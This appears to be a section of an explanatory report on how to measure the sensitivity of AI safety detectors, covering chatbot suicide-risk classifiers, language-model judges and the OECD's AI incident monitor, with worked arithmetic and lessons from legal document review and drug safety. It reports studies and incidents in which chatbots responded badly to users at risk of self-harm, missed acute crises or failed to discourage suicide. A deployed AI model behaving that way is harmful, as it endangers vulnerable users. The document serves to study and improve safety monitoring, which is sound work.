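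Effort to first failure also depends on who the testers are, what the operator pays them and which tools they have. Automated tools can make thousands of attempts in an hour, so a report should give the number of attempts and the computing resources used as well as the hours. The figure describes only the first success. Once someone publishes a working method, the next person needs almost no effort, so the operator also needs to know how quickly it can discover and repair the fault.

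Sensitivity on past attacks is still worth measuring, because a detector that misses known attacks is unlikely to stop new ones. But it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch future weapons or cyberattack attempts at the same rate. The problem is smaller for suicide risk, because most people in crisis aren't trying to defeat a detector, although some do hide what they feel.

### Wrong and disputed labels

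A few labelling mistakes in the calibration set can also make a very high target fail. Suppose an operator has 1,000 cases labelled as real, but 50 of them are harmless and score like other harmless messages. A 99% target allows the detector to miss 10 of the 1,000, so even if it flags all 950 true cases, it must also flag at least 40 of the 50 harmless ones. A threshold low enough to do that flags about 80% of all harmless traffic, or 8 million of the 10 million messages. The binomial rule allows only four misses here, which raises the figure to 92%.

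In general, if the share of wrong labels is larger than the share of cases the detector may miss,

lowest possible false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − target) / share of wrong labels

| Target | 1% of labels wrong | 2% wrong | 5% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 98% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 99% | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 99.5% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

A zero means only that the wrong labels alone don't force any false alarms. With a 95% target and 5% wrong labels, the detector can meet the target without flagging a mislabelled case only if it catches every true case.

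The table shows something close to the worst case. People tend to mislabel messages that sound alarming, and a detector will probably score those messages higher than a request for a recipe, so the threshold doesn't have to fall as far as it does in the table.

Error rates like these do occur. Before Nelson and colleagues used the NVIDIA messages, two clinicians reviewed the 794 labels and changed 55, including 29 from unsafe to safe. The final totals imply that 400 messages were originally labeled unsafe, so the clinicians judged about 7% of those labels wrong. Under the original labels, a 99% target would have allowed four misses, so the filter would have had to flag at least 25 of the 29 messages the clinicians relabeled safe.

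The other 26 changes went from safe to unsafe. Such errors push the threshold in the opposite direction, because an unsafe case labeled safe never enters the calibration set. If the missing cases are the subtle ones, the operator sets the threshold too high and overestimates the detector's sensitivity.

In these examples there is a correct label that somebody got wrong. Often, though, experts disagree about the correct label, and how much they disagree depends on what they are judging. A detector of users in crisis needs labels for the user's risk, while a detector of harmful chatbot answers needs labels for the response. Good agreement on one kind of label is little evidence of good agreement on the other.

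Verily's two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on the user's risk in the simulated messages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.99 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). But 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger explicitly, and the harmless messages were mostly administrative. Real conversations are harder to rate. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), four experts looked for 16 risk factors in 100 transcripts from a German crisis text line for young people. In an earlier validation of the same scale, raters had a median kappa of 0.64 on the individual factors, while an agreement coefficient for their total scores was 0.90. Raters can therefore agree fairly well on the overall level of risk but less well on individual signs of it.

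The rule for settling disagreements affects the threshold. Thomas and colleagues counted a risk factor as absent when the experts split two to two. This is reasonable for a study, but an operator that used the same rule to build a calibration set would leave the most ambiguous cases out of the positives and overestimate its detector's sensitivity.

Synthetic dialogues have a similar problem, because their labels usually come from the instructions given to the model that writes them. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) validated VERA-MH, an automated safety test in which language models play users at different levels of suicide risk. Of 208 ratings by clinicians who read the conversations, 149 (71.6%) matched the intended risk level, and 53 of the 59 mismatches were lower, usually by one step on a four-step scale. An operator that used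 the intended level as the label would therefore count some conversations as high-risk that clinicians wouldn't, with the effect on the threshold described above.

Graders' agreement about the chatbot's response ranges from excellent to very poor, depending largely on the question they are given. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, graders judged whether the chatbot answered directly. They agreed on 97.3% of 300 responses, with a kappa of 0.92. VERA-MH uses broader judgements, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to human care. Three trained clinicians used a detailed form to rate each of 90 conversations on five such points, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.77. All three gave the same rating 75% of the time. When two of them disagreed, most often one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential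 for harm".

OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when they rated its models' responses, according to The Star (2025). *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found far worse agreement among three psychiatrists who rated 360 chatbot responses on eight aspects of safety and quality. Their reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, was between 0.09 and 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The psychiatrists differed consistently, and their average scores were up to 1.69 points apart on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared more about keeping the user engaged, and the third stressed cultural context.

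Adding more raters would not solve that problem. Suppose a strict psychiatrist calls 100 responses harmful and a lenient one calls only 60 of them harmful. A detector that flags exactly those 60 has a sensitivity of 60% by the first standard and 100% by the second. Somebody has to decide which standard the detector should enforce before a sensitivity target is meaningful.

Good agreement with clinicians does not guarantee high sensitivity either. Bentley and colleagues compared four language-model judges with the clinicians' majority ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the clinicians best overall but matched only 77% of their 106 ratings of high potential for harm, while GPT-5.2 agreed slightly less overall and matched 85%. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), by contrast, a language-model judge found 91.5% to 95.2% of the harmful counselling responses but had a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.39 with the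 experts. This combination arises when most of the samples are harmful and the judge also flags many of the harmless ones.

The best remedy is to ask raters a narrower question, since "did the chatbot name a crisis line?" will produce more reliable labels than "was this response safe?". Where a broad judgement is unavoidable, the operator can keep every rater's vote, set the threshold on the cases that all raters consider real, and report sensitivity on the disputed cases separately. The operator should also estimate how many labels are wrong before choosing a target. If 3% are wrong, whether a detector meets a 99% target depends mostly on the label errors. Even unanimous labels describe only how a text reads. Nelson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians detected psychiatric crises only slightly better than chance.

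### Groups and severity behind the average

A detector can meet a target overall and fail badly on one kind of case. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) describes ASTRA, a language-model judge that reads whole therapy conversations and looks for eight kinds of risk, four concerning the user and four the AI therapist. Three clinicians wrote 100 test transcripts. Two raters labelled them, and a third settled disagreements. The team used one set of instructions for the first 50 transcripts and a slightly revised set for the rest.

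Sensitivity ranged from 0.55 to 1.00 across the categories and the two rounds. The next table shows selected results for both rounds together. The case counts follow from the published rates and intervals.

| Kind of risk | Real cases | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User shows thoughts of self-harm | 21 | 1.00 (0.84–1.00) |
| User shows thoughts of harming others | 17 | 0.94 (0.71–1.00) |
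| AI responds badly to thoughts of self-harm | 23 | 0.74 (0.54–0.90) |
| AI is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 25 | 0.68 (0.46–0.85) |

Over all eight categories, ASTRA found 128 of 147 real cases, or 87%. An operator with only that figure wouldn't know that the judge caught every user who showed signs of self-harm but missed a quarter of the AI's bad responses to them. The estimates for individual categories also have wide intervals. The 0.55 for rude or inappropriate remarks, for example, comes from 11 cases, and its interval runs from 0.23 to 0.83. None of the eight categories, including the one with a perfect score, had the 59 cases needed to support a sensitivity of 95% at 95% confidence.

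The groups an operator checks first may not be the ones that matter. Tuzhykov tested the detector Tuteliq on 2,332 synthetic cases in English, Ukrainian and mixtures such as Surzhyk, which combines Ukrainian and Russian. The cases covered six harms, including scams, gambling harm and bullying. The detector did no worse outside English. A company engaged by the vendor commissioned the test, but the vendor had no editorial control.

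| Group | Real cases | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 711 | 88.6% |
| Ukrainian, original texts | 176 | 92.6% |
| Surzhyk | 48 | 97.9% |
| Messages from perpetrators | 814 | 95.1% |
| Victims describing ongoing harm | 258 | 89.9% |
| Third parties reporting ongoing harm | 107 | 63.6% |

The case counts for the three language groups follow from the published rates and intervals.

The detector found 91% of the real cases overall, so it would have met a pooled target of 90% even though it was weak on reports from bystanders. These reports made up 9% of the real cases but 37% of the misses. Tuzhykov submitted these reports without the service's optional settings for reports of harm, so a platform that uses those settings may get different results. Sensitivity was also only 68% on 28 English cases written by a language model from a different developer than the rest, which suggests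 the overall figures are too favourable.

A detector can miss real cases solely because its threshold is too high. For gambling harm in English, every real case had a higher risk score than every harmless one, but the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the real cases. On this test set, a lower threshold would have caught every real case with no false alarms.

Separate targets prevent high sensitivity in one group from masking low sensitivity in another, but each group then needs its own 59 cases for a 95% target. If Tuzhykov had set that target for every combination of six harms, three kinds of speaker and six forms of language, the test would have needed 6,372 real cases instead of 1,179. With many groups, some will also miss their targets by chance. To be 95% confident that all ten groups meet a 95% target, an operator needs 99.5% confidence in each, which takes at least 104 cases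 per group.

An operator therefore has to choose a few groups in advance, preferably those where it expects the detector to perform poorly or where a miss does the most harm. It can then use the lowest threshold that any group requires, which adds false alarms for everyone, or give each group its own threshold. Separate thresholds work for languages, which software can identify easily, but are harder to use for bystander reports, because the operator first needs a reliable way to recognise them.

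A detector can also meet a fixed sensitivity target while missing the most severe cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 real cases involve immediate danger. A detector that misses all 50 and catches everything else has a sensitivity of 95%. If the operator counted each of the 50 as ten ordinary cases, the weighted sensitivity would be 66%. The weights are debatable, so a separate minimum sensitivity for the most severe cases is probably easier to defend.

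Severe cases can be hard to detect. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study in which older chatbots underrated the most acute cases among veterans and overrated the least acute. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites research in which chatbots sometimes showed crisis resources in lower-risk situations but missed more obvious high-risk ones. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* reports on a 2026 study in which the product's crisis alerts were inconsistent when users described specific plans. These studies tested chatbots rather than standalone detectors, but they are reason enough to measure sensitivity on severe cases separately.

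### Messages, conversations and people

With a false-positive rate of just 0.1% per message, a harmless user who sends 500 messages has a 39% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), assuming errors are independent. If every user sent that many messages in a week and, as OpenAI estimated, 0.15% of users were at risk, only about one in 260 flagged users would be at risk, even if the detector found all of them.

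But real errors cluster, because people return to the same subjects. Detectors that read earlier messages as context increase the clustering, since one grim joke can raise the scores of the next 20 messages. As a result, fewer people receive false alarms, although the total is still one for every two users on average.

| False alarms per affected user | Harmless users flagged at least once |
| --- | --- |
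| 1.3 (independent errors) | 39% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 1% |

An operator can find its own place in this table by counting how many different users its flags come from.

Misses also cluster, which is more dangerous. Suppose a detector catches half of all worrying messages and each person in crisis sends ten. If its errors are independent, it flags 99.9% of these people at least once. If it instead catches every message from half of them and none from the rest, its sensitivity per message is still 50%, but it flags only half of the people.

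People who write a lot can also dominate a per-message sensitivity figure. Among 100 people in crisis, ten might send 91 worrying messages each while the other 90 send one each. A detector that flags all 910 messages from the first group and 40 of the 90 from the second catches 95% of the messages but only 50 of the 100 people.

Some harm isn't visible in any single message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request may look ordinary until one knows about earlier signs of distress, possibly in a different conversation. Scoring a conversation by its highest-scoring message doesn't help in such cases. Suppose each of ten messages triples the odds that the user is at risk, starting from 1 to 1,999. Any one message alone raises the probability to 0.15%, too low for most thresholds. If the messages are independent evidence, all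 ten together raise it to about 97%.

A detector that reads the whole conversation can combine such signs, which is why Szoke and colleagues built ASTRA that way. About half of the risks in their transcripts were subtle, and the judge still found every user who showed signs of self-harm. But the transcripts had at most about 60 turns, and the team notes that a long conversation can bury an important signal. In the Tuteliq test, sensitivity was lower on conversations than on single messages (88% vs. 93%), and the false-positive rate was higher (3.1% vs. 1.0%). Verily's filter has no published results on conversations, since both of its test sets contained only single messages.

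OpenAI introduced safety summaries to address risk that spans several conversations. These are short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. In OpenAI's multi-conversation tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. The tests also measure the chatbot's responses, not how many people at risk the system recognises. Keeping the notes reduces users' privacy, and a wrong note could make a user's later messages look dangerous for as long as it is kept.

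An operator that alerts relatives needs to know what share of people in crisis it flags in time, and what share of harmless users it flags in a month. It therefore has to calibrate on complete user histories, replayed message by message, and assign each person the highest score they reach before the deadline. The 59 cases for a 95% target become 59 people, with all of a person's messages counted as one case.

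## Can classifiers of AI incident reports be held to a sensitivity target?

Some detectors scan news reports, rather than conversations, for AI incidents (events in which an AI system has contributed to harm) so that governments and researchers can see what goes wrong and how often. An operator can hold such a classifier to a sensitivity target for incidents that reach the news, but not for those that nobody reports, which are probably the majority.

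### How the OECD's monitor works

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It calls an event an incident if an AI system led directly or indirectly to harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024:

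1. Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an event. It passes on the events it has tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and drops those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger one, GPT-4o, checks the rest.
3. The models then classify each article from its content, and the event takes the most common label. If no article qualifies as an incident or hazard, the monitor drops the event.
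4. Another model writes a summary, adds details such as the type of harm, and checks whether the event belongs with an existing entry.

The OECD gives the yield as around 10 entries a day in one place and 30 in another. The process is a cascade, so if GPT-4o mini drops an incident because of a poor summary, the later steps can't recover it. The models also produce labels instead of scores, so there is no threshold to lower. To raise sensitivity, the OECD would have to change the instructions, the models or the voting rule, or get scores using one of the methods available for yes-or-no judges.

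One April 2026 entry, OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises*, concerns the Trusted Contact feature. The monitor labelled the entry a hazard. The stated reason is that the feature could plausibly lead to harm, such as a privacy violation, if it misjudged a user's distress or shared sensitive information, but OpenAI had not yet released it and nobody had reported any harm.

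The entry is based on five articles. The models labelled four as hazards and the fifth as "complementary information", a label for context and updates. The explanation for the fifth label mentions the same possible harms and lack of actual harm as the others, but concludes that the article mainly provides background. If that had been the only article, the monitor might not have listed the event.

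### The published error rates

The OECD's description of the current process includes no error rates. OECD's *Event Registry data* gives a sensitivity of 90% and a precision of 89% for the classifier the OECD used before November 2024, which was a much smaller model. That model read one sentence at a time and judged whether it described an AI incident involving two named things, such as a carmaker and its driver-assistance system.

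The test set had 245 positive examples and 94 negative ones that were chosen to resemble the positives. With so few examples, the true sensitivity could be from about 85% to 93%. The 89% precision is high mainly because 72% of the examples were positive. The model must have flagged about 27 of the 94 negatives, a false-positive rate of 29%. At that rate, precision would be 6% if 2% of sentences described an incident, though ordinary news is probably easier to reject. Neither sensitivity nor precision measures the share of incidents the monitor found, because an incident usually appears in many sentences and articles.

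### Human editors

Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles, court filings and other documents, and human editors decide which of them describe an incident. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an incident must be a specific event with harm or near harm, and the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors also search for an existing record of the event, so that a later article or lawsuit becomes another report on the same incident instead of a new incident.

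*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two collections. The database had 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The monitor's total is larger partly because it includes duplicates and stories about general trends. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage of the same incident can become a separate entry.

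The database's sensitivity is also unknown, because editors can remove duplicates and doubtful cases but can't review incidents that nobody submits. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and 123 named people account for 84% of submissions.

The OECD could usefully test its classifier by counting how many of the database's known incidents appear in its own monitor. But the two collections draw on much of the same news, so the result would overestimate the share of all incidents that the monitor finds, as capture–recapture does when two detectors miss the same cases.

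### From the classifier to the monitor

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database: the harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI's part in it, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. A classifier affects only the last two of these filters.

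If the news covers 20% of incidents and the classifier catches 95% of those, the monitor finds 0.20 × 0.95, or 19%, of all incidents. A perfect classifier would raise this to only 20%, while doubling news coverage to 40% of incidents would raise it to 38%. Nobody knows the true share for AI, and it surely differs by type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include dramatic, English-language cases with an identifiable victim, such as a fatal self-driving car crash. They think a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes is much less likely to appear.

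Mandatory reporting could help, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the rules in the EU, California and New York cover few systems or only very severe harms, and don't require authorities to publish the reports.

### Articles and events

Even for reported incidents, the classifier's sensitivity per article differs from its sensitivity per event. Suppose it recognises 70% of the articles about real incidents, and its errors are independent from one article to the next.

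| Articles about the event | Events found if one recognised article is enough | Events found if most articles must be recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83.7% |

The OECD's description is unclear about which rule applies when one article qualifies and the others seem unrelated. Under either rule, the monitor is more likely to find incidents that get more coverage. If one article is enough, the monitor needs a sensitivity of only 45% per article to find 95% of events covered by five articles, but 95% to find the same share of events covered by one.

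A sensitivity target set per article therefore gives more weight to well-publicised incidents. Suppose half of all reported incidents have five articles each and half have one. Five sixths of the articles then concern the first group. A classifier that detects 70% of the articles in each group finds 85% of the incidents under the one-article rule. A classifier that detects 80% of the articles in the first group and 20% in the second also has a sensitivity of 70% per article, but it finds only 60% of the incidents.

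The classifier's errors are correlated, because newspapers often print the same agency story. If all five articles are copies of one text, the classifier is likely to miss all of them or none, and sensitivity for the event stays close to 70%. An operator should set the target per event and check it separately on events with a single article.

### Incident or hazard?

A target of detecting 95% of incidents also requires agreement on what an incident is. As *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains, the definition affects what people monitor, report and investigate, and the main collections use different ones. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice, the AI Incident Database counts this near miss as an incident. Under the OECD's definition it would be a hazard, because no harm occurred. The database records risks that have not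 yet led to any event separately, as "issues". In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) report a backlog of such submissions, which built up because they didn't meet the definition of an incident.

The boundary between incidents and hazards is hard to apply even within one collection. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* labels 850 planned job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident, on the grounds that job losses violate labour rights. It labels a warning by Hyderabad's police about AI-assisted cyberattacks as a hazard because "no actual harm or incident has occurred yet", although the entry's summary mentions significant financial fraud.

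Suppose the news covers 100 real incidents, and the classifier labels 85 as incidents, labels 10 as hazards, and discards five. Its sensitivity is 95% if either label counts as a detection, but 85% if only "incident" does. A government that wants to hear about every serious event can accept the first measure, but a researcher who counts incidents needs the second.

More careful human labelling may not settle these cases. In a small pilot for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the severity of harm in ten incidents from the database, and their agreement was only 0.31 (weighted kappa). The pilot concerned severity, not the line between incident and hazard, but both judgements depend on how much harm a news report establishes.

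### Why a rising count can mislead

A change of classifier can look like a trend in AI incidents. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 AI events each day are real incidents or hazards, and a new model keeps the sensitivity at 95% but raises the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 1%. The monitor's daily entries rise by a fifth, from about 24 to 29, although the number of real incidents and hazards is the same. New instructions can have a similar effect. In MIT's pilot, four of eight language models initially agreed with the experts on legal risk levels less than chance would predict. After the team clarified the instructions, the best model agreed with the experts as much as the two experts agreed with each other, though the team tested the changes on the same ten incidents.

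The OECD's monitor replaced its classifier in November 2024. Its categories have also changed, since the reasons it now publishes refer to "complementary information" and "beneficial use", neither of which is among the three categories in its method description. The OECD is relabelling its older entries with the new method. If it relabels only the events that the old classifier collected, it will remove false alarms but not recover the incidents that classifier missed, so the data will understate the number of incidents in earlier years.

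Coverage also changes. Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among users in the United States, or failed to discourage it.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
| Distinct cases among them | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Estimated conversations with such a response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

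The estimate in the last row is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to all chatbots. By the same method, conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm tripled, so the risk per conversation fell by more than 40% while entries rose almost tenfold.

Dividing incident counts by total AI news only partly corrects for changes in coverage. In a January talk, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of AI-related events stayed stable. But if AI news doubles because of stories about stock prices and incident reports grow by half, the incident share falls by a quarter. An operator can measure the effect of a new classifier by running the old and new versions on the same months of news, but it needs outside data to distinguish changes in coverage from changes in harm.

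### What document review can teach

Lawyers who search document collections already use sensitivity targets, which they call recall targets. In US lawsuits, each side searches its own files, and the other side wants evidence that the search was thorough. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered all parties to follow a set search method. eDiscovery Today's *Validation Protocol in In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2025) describes the order as a frequently cited model for validation.

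Reviewers can check a search by reading a random sample of the documents that the software discarded. The share of these that are relevant is the elusion rate. According to the law firm Sidley, the parties in the copyright case *Tremblay v. OpenAI* disagreed in 2024 over whether to use recall or elusion.

The elusion rate, the share of unselected documents that are relevant, can be low even when recall is poor. Suppose 10,000 of a million documents are relevant and each of two searches selects 20,000 documents. The first finds 8,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 80% and its elusion rate is 0.2%. The second finds only 2,000, so its recall is 20%, but its elusion rate is only 0.8%. The sample must be large enough to distinguish these rates. The parties in *Tremblay* proposed either 98% confidence with a margin of two percentage points or 95% with a margin of five, which by the usual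 formula means sampling about 3,400 or 385 documents. A sample of 385 would contain about one relevant document after the first search and three after the second. Tradennick and Pickens warn that proving sufficient recall is especially difficult when few documents are relevant.

The same check would work for the OECD's classifier with a manageable amount of reading. If the monitor lists 30 of 1,000 events a day and all the entries are correct, a sensitivity of 95% allows about 576 misses a year among 354,000 discarded events. By the rule of three, reviewers who read about 1,800 random discarded events and found no misses could claim 95% sensitivity. With 10 entries a day, they would have to read about 5,600. Both samples are far smaller than the 119,000 messages in the chatbot example, because incidents are much more common in AI news than suicidal users are in chatbot traffic.

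A company in a lawsuit has its documents on its own servers, so a sample can reveal what the search missed, but an incident monitor has no collection of unreported incidents to sample. Sampling the events the monitor discarded also won't reveal stories that Event Registry never tagged as being about AI, as might happen when a newspaper blames "the computer" for a wrongly refused benefit. To cover those stories, reviewers would have to sample Event Registry's other articles as well. In a lawsuit, an opponent can also challenge the search and a judge can settle disputes about method, while nobody has a comparable role for the OECD's monitor.

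### What drug safety can teach

Drug regulators have long relied on reports from doctors and patients about suspected side effects, but most cases go unreported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Even severe reactions can be missed. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* notes that only 4% of 674 Canadian episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national reporting programme. If 6% of reactions are reported and software catches 95% of those reports, regulators find 5.7% of the reactions.

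These figures exist because researchers compared the reports with more thorough counts from hospitals and general practices. AI researchers could do the same for particular harms, for example by checking how many crises in a chatbot company's logs appear in an incident database. The company would have to grant access, and the logs would not show what happened to the user afterwards.

Drug-safety experts have also considered how to evaluate screening software. In *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, Norén and colleagues (2025) show how targets based on the consequences of errors can match a model's performance to its practical value. They expect the principles to apply in other fields where real cases are scarce, and an AI incident monitor could use the same approach.

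A reporting system can be useful despite such low sensitivity because a regulator often needs only a few similar reports to start investigating a medicine. If 100 people suffer the same reaction and each case has an independent 6% chance of being reported, the regulator has a 94% chance of receiving at least three reports. Software that catches 95% of reports lowers this chance to 93%, and software that catches 80% lowers it to 86%.

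An incident monitor can discover recurring AI harms in the same way, such as a type of scam that affects thousands of people. It is harder to judge how common these harms are, because there is little public data on the use of AI systems, whereas drug regulators can often compare reports with the number of prescriptions. The approach also fails for a harm that occurs only once or twice. If each incident has a 19% chance of appearing in the monitor, a harm that occurs once has an 81% chance of being missed, and another disaster may happen before a similar case is reported.
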